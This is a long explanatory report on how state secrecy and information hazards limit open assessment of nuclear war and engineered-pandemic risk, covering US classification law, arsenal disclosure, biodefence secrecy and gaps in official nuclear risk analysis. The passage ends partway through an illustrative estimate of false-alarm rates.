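# Secrecy and Information Hazards in Nuclear and Biological Risk Assessment

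## What an open risk assessment needs and what can be withheld from it

Secrecy and information hazards are the two main obstacles to openly assessing the risk of nuclear or biological catastrophe. Governments hold much of the evidence about weapons, adversaries and defences, and forbid its release. Other evidence is legal to publish but could help an attacker if published in detail. A scientific panel that works in the open therefore sees only part of the evidence, and has reason to leave some of that out of its reports.

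Both secrecy and information hazards limited *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 study of engineered disease. The US Department of Defense had asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science, to judge how much concern synthetic biology (the tools for modifying organisms or creating new ones) deserved. The committee could not say how likely an engineered pandemic is, because its members had no access to intelligence about who might want to misuse biology or what those people were able to do. Without it, they wrote, the likelihood of harm "cannot be fully estimated". They described their findings in terms of "concern" instead of "risk". They also limited the detail in their examples of misuse, which were "neither comprehensive nor enabling", meaning that nobody could follow them as instructions.

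Because the committee avoided classified material, it could take comments from scientists outside government while it worked, and could publish the result. But this left the last step to the sponsor. The committee noted that the sponsor could combine its findings with classified information to assess the actual risks, though outsiders would have no way to check that assessment.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

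The committee could report on only one part of the problem because a risk estimate has separate components. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, reports that the literature mostly treats terrorism risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Willis, Morral, Kelly and colleagues at RAND (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, attached a measure to each. People pose a threat when they have both the intent and the capability to do damage, and the measure of threat is the probability that they attack a particular target in a particular way within a set period, such as a year. Vulnerability is the probability that damage follows if they do attack. Consequence is the size and type of the damage if the attack succeeds. The product of the three is the expected loss per year:

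risk = P(attack) × P(damage, given an attack) × average loss, given damage

A gap in one part of an assessment can make the whole estimate uncertain, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 10 chance of causing damage and, if it did, would kill a million people. If the yearly probability of the attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year. If an assessor can say only that the yearly probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 deaths a year, and refining the other two numbers will not narrow that range.

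Not all agencies use the words this way. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 lexicon, which the federal emergency agency FEMA reproduces, defines a vulnerability as a physical feature or way of operating that leaves something open to exploitation. Describing vulnerability in this sense means listing weak points rather than giving a probability, and such a list is awkward to publish.

Aven and Guikema (2015), in *Risk Analysis*, raised the deeper objection that a function of probability and consequence misdescribes terrorism risk, because that risk comes from people and organisations who adapt to one another. A government that strengthens one target may just move the attack to another. The objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to published assessments, since an attacker can read them and adapt to them too. Threat, vulnerability and consequence are still good headings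 for sorting evidence, even where multiplying them is too simple.

Analysts assess threat, vulnerability and consequence by tracing risk pathways, the chains of events that lead from present conditions to a harmful outcome. In a simplified pathway to an engineered pandemic, a group decides to cause one, gains the skill and materials, produces a working agent, gets it past any precautions, and starts an outbreak that spreads faster than health services can contain it. The group's intent and its ability to produce the agent make up the threat, the weakness of the precautions is the vulnerability, and the spread of the outbreak determines the consequence. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the steps before it have happened. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear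 Terrorism* (2024) describes this approach as an aid when there are few or no past cases to count, as with nuclear war. In such cases, analysts draw on expert opinion, models and data from similar situations.

The 2024 committee also wanted descriptions of pathways to be realistic and "in principle complete". This creates a problem for open assessments, because a complete pathway starts to resemble a plan. The committee's other advice probably limits the problem. It warned against scenarios so detailed that each one becomes very unlikely, and advised analysts to work with groups of scenarios, described simply enough to analyse. An estimate can therefore leave out some of the detail that would be most useful to an attacker.

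States classify evidence on threat, vulnerability and consequence, the three parts of the estimate. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009 to set uniform US classification rules, lists eight categories of information that officials may classify. The order does not group the categories this way, but most fit fairly easily under one of the three parts.

| Part of the estimate | What the assessor needs to know | What US officials may classify |
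|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who intends an attack, and what they are able to do | Intelligence activities, sources and methods; information from foreign governments |
| Vulnerability | Where defences would fail | Weaknesses and capabilities of installations, infrastructure and protection services; programmes that safeguard nuclear materials |
| Consequence | How much damage a successful attack would do | Military plans and weapons systems; the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction |

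Some entries belong in more than one row. A war plan, for instance, bears on both how likely a nuclear exchange is and how many people it would kill.

Secrecy also restricts the evidence on nuclear weapons more than the evidence on biology. Much of the nuclear evidence comes from inside government programmes. In biology, much of it comes from universities, and the order forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1985 US policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. A biological panel can therefore read much of the science, as the 2018 committee did, but it cannot read the intelligence on people who might misuse that science.

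### What makes an assessment open

An open assessment is a review of evidence whose sources, reasoning and conclusions outsiders can inspect. It must cite evidence that readers can find, and set out its reasoning so that they can trace it from evidence to conclusion and change an assumption to see how the conclusion changes. People outside the project must also review the work. One of the 2024 National Academies committee's principles of good risk analysis is that decision makers, stakeholders and peer reviewers should be able to inspect the assumptions, scenarios, models and results. The committee added that this takes significant effort beyond the analysis itself.

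The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, bases its reports mainly on published literature. Its authors cite that literature and state how confident they are in their main findings. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the panel publishes those comments with the authors' replies.

Nuclear risk analysis rarely works like that, as the 2024 study illustrates. Its committee collected information in classified meetings over seven months. The subtitle describes the public text as an expanded abbreviation of a "CUI version", meaning one that contains controlled unclassified information, which the US government restricts without classifying it. The tables name the agencies and officials who briefed the committee and describe each one's method in a phrase, such as war games or "intel-driven assessments". They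 show that US Strategic Command has a method for assessing the risk that deterrence fails, and that the method accounts for an adversary's likely reasoning, but they contain no estimate that the method produced. The 2018 committee, by contrast, chose to see less so that it could publish more freely.

### Secret information and hazardous information

Classified information is information whose disclosure a state restricts by law for national security reasons. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and divided such hazards into types. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his scheme, includes the data hazard, where specific data such as a weapon blueprint create the risk, and the attention hazard, where drawing attention to something already known creates it.

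Classification is a legal status and hazard is an effect on the world, and a piece of information can have either without the other.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | Key design concepts of a nuclear weapon | A record that an official classified only to hide a mistake |
| **Public** | A 2001 paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice | World Health Organization counts of human cases of avian influenza |

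Some classified information is harmless. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal an administrative error or prevent embarrassment. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records that Congress also passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. Congress would hardly have needed that law if officials classified only dangerous information.

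Lewis and colleagues' example of a hazardous public fact comes from the mousepox paper, which anyone can still read. Australian researchers were looking for a way to control mouse populations when they found that their altered virus could defeat a vaccine. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people worried that somebody might try the same thing with smallpox.

People also misjudge hazards. In 2013 researchers believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence, though no state had classified it. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings about how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues take the episode as a sign that too much caution can hinder risk assessment, because withholding the sequence reduced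 the number of groups able to work on the toxin.

Secrecy keeps evidence from a risk assessor, while an information hazard limits what the assessor may tell others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) illustrates the second limit. It examines whether large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) help beginners with biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that a piece of information or a tool provides. The researchers found that people with limited training in bioscience could perform at or above expert level with a model's help. Secrecy was no obstacle for the researchers, since they had all their own results. They published aggregate results but left out any operational detail that could aid misuse, so readers have to take some of the underlying evidence on trust. They described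 the finding itself as a potential attention hazard, but argued that concealing it would have hidden a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it.

Secrecy can limit what assessors tell others as well as what they learn, because those who gain access to classified evidence accept a duty not to repeat it. Concern about information hazards can also prevent evidence from being produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes both barriers in its discussion of biological and chemical weapons. Researchers who test whether AI helps people with weapons work risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so they often measure performance on similar but harmless tasks. Data on how states use AI for these purposes is often classified, and some developers' test results are never published because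 they are sensitive.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical bottlenecks they face stays confidential to prevent misuse. Although this evidence is withheld because it is hazardous, the effect on the panel is the same as if a state had classified it. When one assessor prudently leaves such evidence out, the next has to work without it.

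Under the executive order, officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that they do not reveal separately. A risk assessment is such a compilation. The rule covers only information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it would not normally apply to an independent panel's own synthesis of public sources, but it might apply to a study that the government paid for.

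### Securitized hazards

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, gave an account of how whole subjects, and not just single documents, become secret. They called the process securitization. Somebody with authority, usually in government, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, measures that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate. A claim that the audience rejects is only a "securitizing move". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes their description of securitization as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". It also points out that road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

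A securitized hazard is a danger that governments treat as a matter of national security, keeping evidence and decisions from ordinary public scrutiny. The term is narrower than the theory behind it, since secrecy is only one of the measures that securitization can justify. It does not imply that anyone has exaggerated the danger; nuclear war is a securitized hazard and would be a catastrophe. Securitization makes a hazard harder to assess because secrecy can cover the whole subject, including harmless facts, and because the officials who decide what to release are often the ones whose claims an assessment would test.

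Some critics of securitization theory want more securitization. Critical Legal Thinking cites the argument that governments should securitize climate change to mobilise enough resources against it. That might bring money and urgency, but it might also endanger the free access to evidence on which the IPCC depends. Disease is already treated both as a public health matter and as a security matter. Health agencies publish counts of people who catch avian influenza from birds, while evidence about who might spread such a virus on purpose goes to intelligence services.

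## Why states keep weapons, intelligence and biodefence information secret

Suppose an informant tells a US intelligence agency that a foreign group is trying to obtain a dangerous virus. A panel estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic would want that report but would almost certainly not get it. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets out the rules that would keep the report from the panel. The office, part of the US National Archives, supervises the classification system, and its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes the order as still in force in August 2026.

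### From first decision to release

Only certain officials can classify new information: the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials to whom the power is delegated in writing. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records 1,661 such delegations. To classify the informant's report, one of these officials would have to find that the government owns, produced or controls it, that it falls into one of the order's eight categories, and that its disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security". The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage.

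The informant's report would easily pass the test. The test does not cover how the information would benefit the public or a risk assessor. The order allows an agency head to weigh the public interest later, when considering release, but only in exceptional cases.

The damage expected from disclosure also determines the classification level, which is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one, and those with significant doubt about whether to classify information at all should leave it unclassified.

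Anyone with access who quotes or summarises a classified report must copy its markings into the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. Official figures in Price's *National Archives* (2017) show 39,240 original decisions in the 2016 fiscal year and 55.2 million derivative ones, or about 1,400 for each original. One official's view of the likely damage from disclosure can therefore determine the classification of a great many documents that the official never sees.

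To read the report, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". Agencies can waive the need to know for historians and some former officials, but the order has no such waiver for people who study future risks. Leaked information stays classified, so even if a newspaper printed the informant's story, officials would still be unable to confirm it.

The official who classifies the report also sets a date for its release, normally within 10 years and at most 25. Records of permanent historical value lose their protection automatically after 25 years, unless the agency claims one of nine exemptions. Most exempt records come out after 50 years, but those that would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer. The informant's name could stay secret for 75 years, or longer if an appeals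 panel agreed.

People can ask an agency to review a document sooner. If it refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives. However, intelligence agencies have to consider requests only from US citizens and permanent residents, so they could ignore requests from many members of an international panel.

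### Nuclear data that is secret from creation

Nuclear weapons data falls under a separate and stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody creates it, without an official having to decide that it is sensitive. It remains secret until the government removes it from the category.

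Under the Act, information is secret until an official declassifies it, the reverse of the default under the executive order. The 25-year deadline does not apply to Restricted Data, which can be declassified only after the Department of Energy finds that publication would pose no undue risk to the country's defence and security.

The definition also has no exception for private work, so on the government's reading, a physicist with no clearance who worked out a weapon design from textbooks would be creating secret data. The courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows this, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before an appeals court could rule. US law has no equivalent for biology, so a university biologist's discovery starts out unclassified, however dangerous it is.

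A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, covers the military use of nuclear weapons, including how many there are and where they are stored. Despite its name, this information is still secret, and the Departments of Energy and Defense must agree before releasing any of it. Each disclosure of the size of the US arsenal therefore requires a separate decision rather than following a schedule.

Britain relies more on punishing disclosure than on detailed public rules for classifying information. Its classification levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to disclose defence information without authority if the disclosure is damaging. Any unauthorised disclosure by members of the intelligence services about their work is a crime, whether or not it is damaging. Departments transfer most historical records to the National Archives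 after about 20 years but can hold back sensitive ones.

France has had two classification levels, Secret and Très Secret, since 2021. Its archives law generally opens defence secrets after 50 years, but it permanently closes records that would help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The US treats weapon designs similarly, but the French rule also names biological weapons. Israel goes further than either country and does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

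### What governments gain from secrecy

The most widely accepted reason for secrecy is to keep weapon designs from people who would build them. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya documents on the design of a nuclear warhead, and Libya handed the documents over after it abandoned its weapons programme in 2003. Such documents remain dangerous as they age, because a design that worked decades ago would still work. This is presumably why US and French law let governments keep weapon designs secret for longer than almost any other information.

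Governments also keep intelligence secret to protect the sources and methods behind it. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its military stockpile. Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the number closer to 4,400 in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The commander may have had better evidence or just made different assumptions. Outsiders cannot tell which, because releasing the evidence could expose an agent or reveal what a satellite can see. Sources can stay sensitive for decades. In the 1940s the United States began decrypting Soviet intelligence messages, which helped expose spies in its atomic bomb project, but it did not publish them until 1995.

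States keep forces and plans secret for a different reason, to leave an adversary unsure what it would face. When Britain stopped publishing its number of operational warheads in 2021, the government argued that ambiguity complicates an aggressor's calculations. On 2 March 2026, President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal, as Flatoff reported in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). European Pravda's *Macron* (2026) quotes his reason for withholding the figures as "to put an end to any speculation".

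That reason is odd, since people speculate more when they have no figures. *More warheads, less transparency* (Barone, 2026) gives a more convincing explanation, that Macron wanted France's adversaries to fear it and to be less certain about its forces. But an adversary that does not know the size of an arsenal may assume the worst and build more weapons. The United States published its total for most of the 2010s without any obvious loss of deterrence, although a country with thousands of warheads has less to lose by publishing than one with a few hundred.

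Governments conceal vulnerabilities because an enemy could exploit them. All nuclear-armed states are very secretive about their nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. An enemy who knew of a flaw might be able to block an order or fake a warning. Kristensen and Korda report that artificial intelligence now contributes to many of these systems, but they report only an assumption that it mainly does support work, such as maintenance and training, rather than helping to decide on a launch. The difference matters a great deal to the risk of accidental war, so assessors especially need to know which is true, but governments have a real reason to keep it secret.

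Some secrecy protects officials from embarrassment or scrutiny. The US order forbids this, but the motive is hard to prove because the person who classifies a document can usually give a respectable reason. The US Atomic Energy Commission recorded the motive in a 1947 memorandum instructing staff to keep documents about experiments on humans secret because releasing them might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public learned of the instruction only in the 1990s, when the government investigated its own Cold War radiation experiments. The surviving evidence cannot show whether officials wrote many similar instructions or very few, since officials with this motive have every reason not to record it.

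### Secret biodefence and the weapons ban

Governments withhold biodefence information for most of the same reasons. A threat study can reveal what intelligence agencies know about a hostile group, and its ranking of dangerous biological agents could help that group choose one. A list of gaps in defences shows which attacks a country could not detect or treat, and closing one with a new vaccine or sensor can take years. Laboratory findings raise a problem closer to that of weapon designs. Testing whether a pathogen could resist a treatment may help defenders, but an attacker could learn from a positive result that the idea works.

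The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) was meant to do all three kinds of work. The US Department of Homeland Security presented the idea in 2003, less than two years after anthrax spores sent by post killed five people. The centre would study present and future biological threats, look for weaknesses, estimate the consequences of attacks and analyse evidence from biological crimes. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes a 2004 presentation of the centre's planned research on known, emerging and genetically engineered pathogens. At that stage, the government intended to classify all of this research.

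The department sent its first bioterrorism risk assessment to the White House in January 2006, and classified that too. Battelle, a research contractor, had completed it in nine months. The assessment was meant to help decide which biodefence research the country needed, and in December 2006 Battelle won the contract to run NBACC. The company thus had a part in both the secret assessment and the largely secret research it was guiding. This was not improper, and few organisations have the necessary expertise, but outside scientists had little chance to notice if the assessment exaggerated a threat or missed one.

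Secrecy gave foreign governments a further reason to worry, because it made it harder to tell whether biological work was legal. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The legality of much biological work therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory that modifies a pathogen to test a vaccine may use the same equipment, and even take some of the same steps, as one developing a weapon. Observers can judge the purpose partly from the scale of the work, the people in charge and what they publish, but secrecy hides most of this evidence.

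The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could examine secret biodefence work and reassure other states. Governments' assurances are also less credible because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, partly using civilian institutes as cover. Okutani records that many biodefence experts raised concerns about US compliance and about other countries copying the American approach. If several states did secret "defensive" work on new threats, each could take the others' work as proof that it needed to do more.

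Something similar had happened in the 1940s. In 1942 a scientific committee advised the US government that it needed to understand biological attack to defend against it. The United States and Britain had little evidence about enemy programmes, so they assumed that Germany and Japan had probably already done whatever they themselves could do. Okutani recounts that Germany in fact had no such weapons programme, and that Japan was using cruder methods than the Allies feared. By the end of the war the US programme had cost more than $44 million and was larger and more sophisticated than anything its enemies had. In 1949 another committee suggested that the United States might be behind, again basing its advice on what was scientifically possible instead of on what enemies were known to have. A year later the military decided to acquire biological weapons. President Nixon ended the offensive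 programme in 1969.

This history is good evidence that secrecy can make a threat look bigger than it is, but weaker evidence about NBACC, which worked under a treaty that did not exist in the 1940s. Members of that treaty have also agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes, though many have not submitted them regularly. NBACC also made some of its work public, including research published in 2020 on how quickly sunlight inactivates the virus that causes COVID-19. Such publications help to show that a laboratory does useful defensive work, but they cannot rule out that it also does something else.

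Okutani sets out both sides of the dispute over openness. Greater transparency would reassure other countries and improve the science, because more people could find mistakes, but publishing some results would carry serious risks. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can disclose how much it spends, what its research is for and who reviews it, while withholding the results that would help an attacker.

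### How much secrecy is unnecessary

Almost everyone who oversees the US system thinks it classifies too much. In its 2024 report, the oversight office told the president that overclassification was a longstanding problem that erodes public trust and puts national security at risk. The Public Interest Declassification Board, the official body that advises on releasing records, calls the problem chronic in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) and says it slows the sharing of intelligence. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said in 2004 that three quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be secret. That figure was his impression, but few outsiders have read as much classified material.

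Official counts offer only indirect evidence. Release rates are highest when somebody has asked for a document. Price (2015), in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*, reports that agencies reviewed 597,498 pages on request in the 2014 fiscal year and kept 34,710 of them, about 6%, entirely secret. They released some of the other pages only in part.

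The appeals panel reviews cases that agencies have either refused or not decided. In the 2024 fiscal year it ruled on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part and keeping the other 7 secret. It released in full one set of papers, about US involvement in Laos in 1961, that had been entirely secret.

People request documents that they think they have a chance of getting, and many of those documents are old, so these figures do not mean that 80% or 94% of all secrets are unnecessary. They are better evidence that agencies keep documents secret too long than that the documents should never have been classified. A paper about Laos, for example, might have deserved protection in 1961 but not in 2024. For a panel studying past nuclear crises, though, keeping a record secret for decades too long is almost as bad as classifying it needlessly.

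In the 2024 report, inspectors also found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined. The most common fault was a missing list of sources. This figure shows careless paperwork, and perhaps a system too large for anyone to run properly, but it is not a rate of overclassification. The inspectors also reviewed nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify, and eight failed to meet the rules in some way.

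The number of officials with the power to classify new information fell by more than half between 2004 and 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* counted 4,007 of them. The office still thinks that many of the remaining officials do not need this power. At one agency, four people held it and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

Getting documents released is slow. More than 1,200 appeals were pending in August 2026, over half of them filed because an agency had missed its deadline to respond. The panel decided only 14 appeals in the 2024 fiscal year and closed another 44 without a ruling. Incentives probably explain some of the delay, since officials may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but rarely face consequences for withholding something harmless.

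Defenders of the system reply that a document that looks harmless by itself may be revealing when combined with others. A delivery date, a budget line and a photograph might together show where a government stores its weapons, even if each reveals nothing alone. Kristensen and Korda's work supports this argument. They estimate arsenals from observed forces and from the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium each country is thought to have made, and their estimate for Russia was within about 5% of the US military's figure. Foreign intelligence services can presumably do at least as well.

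But the argument could justify withholding nearly everything, because almost any fact could be part of a larger picture. It is also hard to test, because only someone who already knows the secret can tell whether a fragment points to it. The US order's rule on compilations limits the argument by requiring that the connection revealed by the combined items itself meet the test of damage. A vague possibility that someone might one day use a fact does not meet that test. The fairest conclusion is that some harmless-looking documents do need protection, and that officials should have to say what connection they fear.

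### What nuclear-armed states disclose in 2026

Governments now publish less about their nuclear weapons than they did a decade ago. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate that nine countries had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026 (*Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Federation of American Scientists, 2025, since updated). Around 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The table compares their estimate of each country's stockpile with what its government discloses.

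| Country | What the government discloses | Estimated military stockpile, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No stockpile total | 4,400 |
| United States | Totals in some years; the latest is 3,748 for September 2023 | 3,700 |
| China | No stockpile total | 620 |
| France | No figures since March 2026; previously "less than 300" | 290 |
| United Kingdom | A ceiling of 260, but no current number since 2021 | 225 |
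| India | No stockpile total | 190 |
| Pakistan | No stockpile total | 170 |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having weapons | 90 |
| North Korea | No stockpile total | 60 |

Whether the United States discloses its warhead total depends heavily on who is in office. The government disclosed the figure between 2010 and 2018, and the Trump administration stopped in 2019. The Biden administration published it in 2021, refused for the next two years, and published it again in 2024. The estimate of 3,700 starts from that last official figure and subtracts the warheads probably retired since. It is therefore much more reliable than the estimates for Pakistan or Israel, which have no official total to build on.

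Sometimes one government publishes an estimate of another's arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* cites a US Defense Department assessment from December 2025 that China had a little more than 600 weapons and could have up to 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030. Such estimates are useful, but a rival government has its own reasons for choosing what to release.

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, gave analysts official numbers for checking their estimates of the two countries' nuclear arsenals, the largest in the world. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required them to exchange data on their deployed forces. It did not cover stored warheads or shorter-range weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The two countries stopped exchanging the publicly available data in 2023,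 and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits and Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions. Keeping the limits would not by itself have brought the data back, because both sides could have promised to stay below 1,550 warheads without giving anyone outside their governments a way to check.

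## What secrecy removes from nuclear and biological risk estimates

Outsiders can estimate the size of most nuclear arsenals, but an arsenal's size is weak evidence of how likely its weapons are to be used. To judge that, an assessor would want war plans, records of past crises and warning failures, and governments' own risk estimates, nearly all of which are secret. In 2019 the US Congress gave independent experts a chance to see some of this evidence when it told the Department of Defense to commission a study of how the government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The result was the National Academies' 2024 study.

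The committee, whose members included a former head of US Strategic Command, first wrote a report from public information alone and then held its seven months of classified meetings. Even then, as the National Academies acknowledge, members saw nothing above the Secret level. Officials also did not give them several Secret documents, including the classified versions of the National Security Strategy and of the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. The committee therefore had to examine the assumptions about nuclear risk behind the national security strategy, one of its assigned tasks, without reading the full strategy.

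After the classified phase, the committee decided that none of its earlier conclusions needed to change. This is encouraging for anyone who works from open sources. But the committee studied methods and did not estimate the risk of war in either phase. Secret evidence could matter much more to an actual estimate.

### Strategic Command's daily assessment

The closest thing to an official estimate of the risk of nuclear war that the committee found is US Strategic Command's assessment of the "risk of strategic deterrence failure", roughly the risk that US threats and defences no longer restrain an adversary. Analysts at the command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, assess each nuclear-armed adversary separately and update the assessments every day as diplomatic, economic and military conditions change. The commander summarises the results each week for the secretary of defense. The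 president received at least two briefings on them early in the crisis over Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

These Strategic Command assessments would probably help a panel estimating the risk of war to judge which dangers were growing. They would not give it a yearly probability, because the method is qualitative. According to the National Academies, Strategic Command takes the scope of the assessment from official strategy documents, which focus it on threats that nuclear-armed adversaries pose to vital US interests. That scope leaves out minor conflicts, newer technologies such as cyber weapons and artificial intelligence, and any launch by accident or mistake.

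The committee also saw a weakness in how the command assesses deliberate war. The command's analysts try to work out an adversary's goals, information and reasoning. The committee preferred methods that follow a scenario through several moves, because these draw more attention to how each side reacts to the other. For example, one government might put its forces on alert as a warning, and the other might mistake this for preparation to attack. Even if each side reasoned sensibly from what it knew, analysts who studied only one side's reasoning could miss the danger.

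### Damage that the official models leave out

Official estimates of the damage from a nuclear war also have gaps. The committee found that the Defense Department's models of nuclear weapons effects, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency maintains, deal mainly with prompt effects that matter to military operations, especially blast and some fallout. The models' estimates of harm to people concentrate on whether troops could still carry out their missions, and they leave out economic, social and political effects. The committee wanted better work on fires, damage to modern cities and changes in the climate. The National Academies took up changes in the climate separately in a 2025 study of environmental effects.

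The agency's modellers knew about most of these gaps, but they need a formal requirement before they model a new kind of damage. Electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics, was the only gap anyone had asked them to fill. The committee found it odd that the military requires a written estimate of collateral damage before it uses conventional weapons but has a narrower requirement for nuclear weapons.

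Models built for military planning can omit even well-documented injuries. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, glass broke over an area nearly 16 times as large as the area of significant structural damage. Cold War planners generally did not think injuries from broken glass mattered militarily, so for decades nobody modelled them well.

*The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) describes a similar history for fire. Planners did not predict the firestorms that followed the bombings of Japan, and investigators later attributed most of the casualties to burns. Yet the military never added fire to its standard calculation of expected damage, because fire is harder to predict than blast. Defense Department scientists also did not consider whether nuclear explosions might damage the ozone layer until the 1970s, when a civilian debate over supersonic airliners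 raised the question. That worry later faded, partly because arsenals shrank.

Frankel and his co-authors think that people have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody can yet assess all its effects. Some existing knowledge remains secret, particularly about how military equipment behaved in tests. But if they are right, a panel with every security clearance would still lack much of the evidence it needed, because nobody has collected it.

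### Few assessments of the overall risk

The committee found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism, though many officials were analysing narrow questions, such as how well a site protects its nuclear material or how to divide a budget.

Part of the reason is how the government divides the work. Intelligence agencies study foreign threats, but under long-standing oversight rules they do not analyse how those threats interact with US plans. They also do not usually assess US vulnerabilities or the consequences of an attack. Whether deterrence fails depends on what both sides do, so the National Academies considered it impossible to analyse the risk without analysing likely US actions. Most officials who make nuclear strategy combined intelligence reports with their own judgement, an approach that is quick but vulnerable to bias and groupthink.

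Scouras observes in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that governments do not usually analyse the failure of deterrence carefully when they form national strategy, even though general impressions of the risk strongly influence that strategy. Public estimates are also based largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, according to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019).

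The committee looked for months and did not find a secret government estimate much better than these, though it could not rule out that one existed above the Secret level. It did find two relatively broad efforts, Strategic Command's assessment and a Department of Homeland Security programme on terrorism. Other agencies either did not know about them or dismissed them, and the committee warned that both might be "underscrutinized and underutilized".

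Secrecy therefore hides useful evidence from outsiders and also keeps weak analysis from people who could improve it. The second effect is harder to prove, because the committee did not judge how well analysts had carried out each assessment, and some of the gaps result from narrow instructions rather than secrecy. Still, an independent expert who read a description of Strategic Command's method would probably have asked about accidental launch. The committee accepted that the command had to protect its sources and some details of its targets, but thought the command could share the general scope and method more widely, including with outside experts who could review them.

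The National Academies published two shortened public editions of the committee's restricted report. The methods chapter in the 2023 edition briefly described Strategic Command's assessment but did not mention that the assessment left out accidental launch or that outside experts could review the method. The longer 2024 edition included both points. The 2023 edition did contain some criticism, since its summary reported that few analyses covered the overall risk. But it is hard to see how an adversary could have used the missing points.

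### An illustrative estimate from false alarms

An outsider without an official estimate of the risk of accidental launch could start from the number of serious false alarms, in which a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. The example below uses invented figures to show how secrecy affects the result.

Suppose the public knows of three serious false alarms in 40 years. If those were the only ones, the rate was 3 ÷ 40, or 0.075 a year. If they were only 20% of the total, there were 15, and the rate was 0.375 a year. Disclosure can be delayed for years. A Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles in September 1983, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s.

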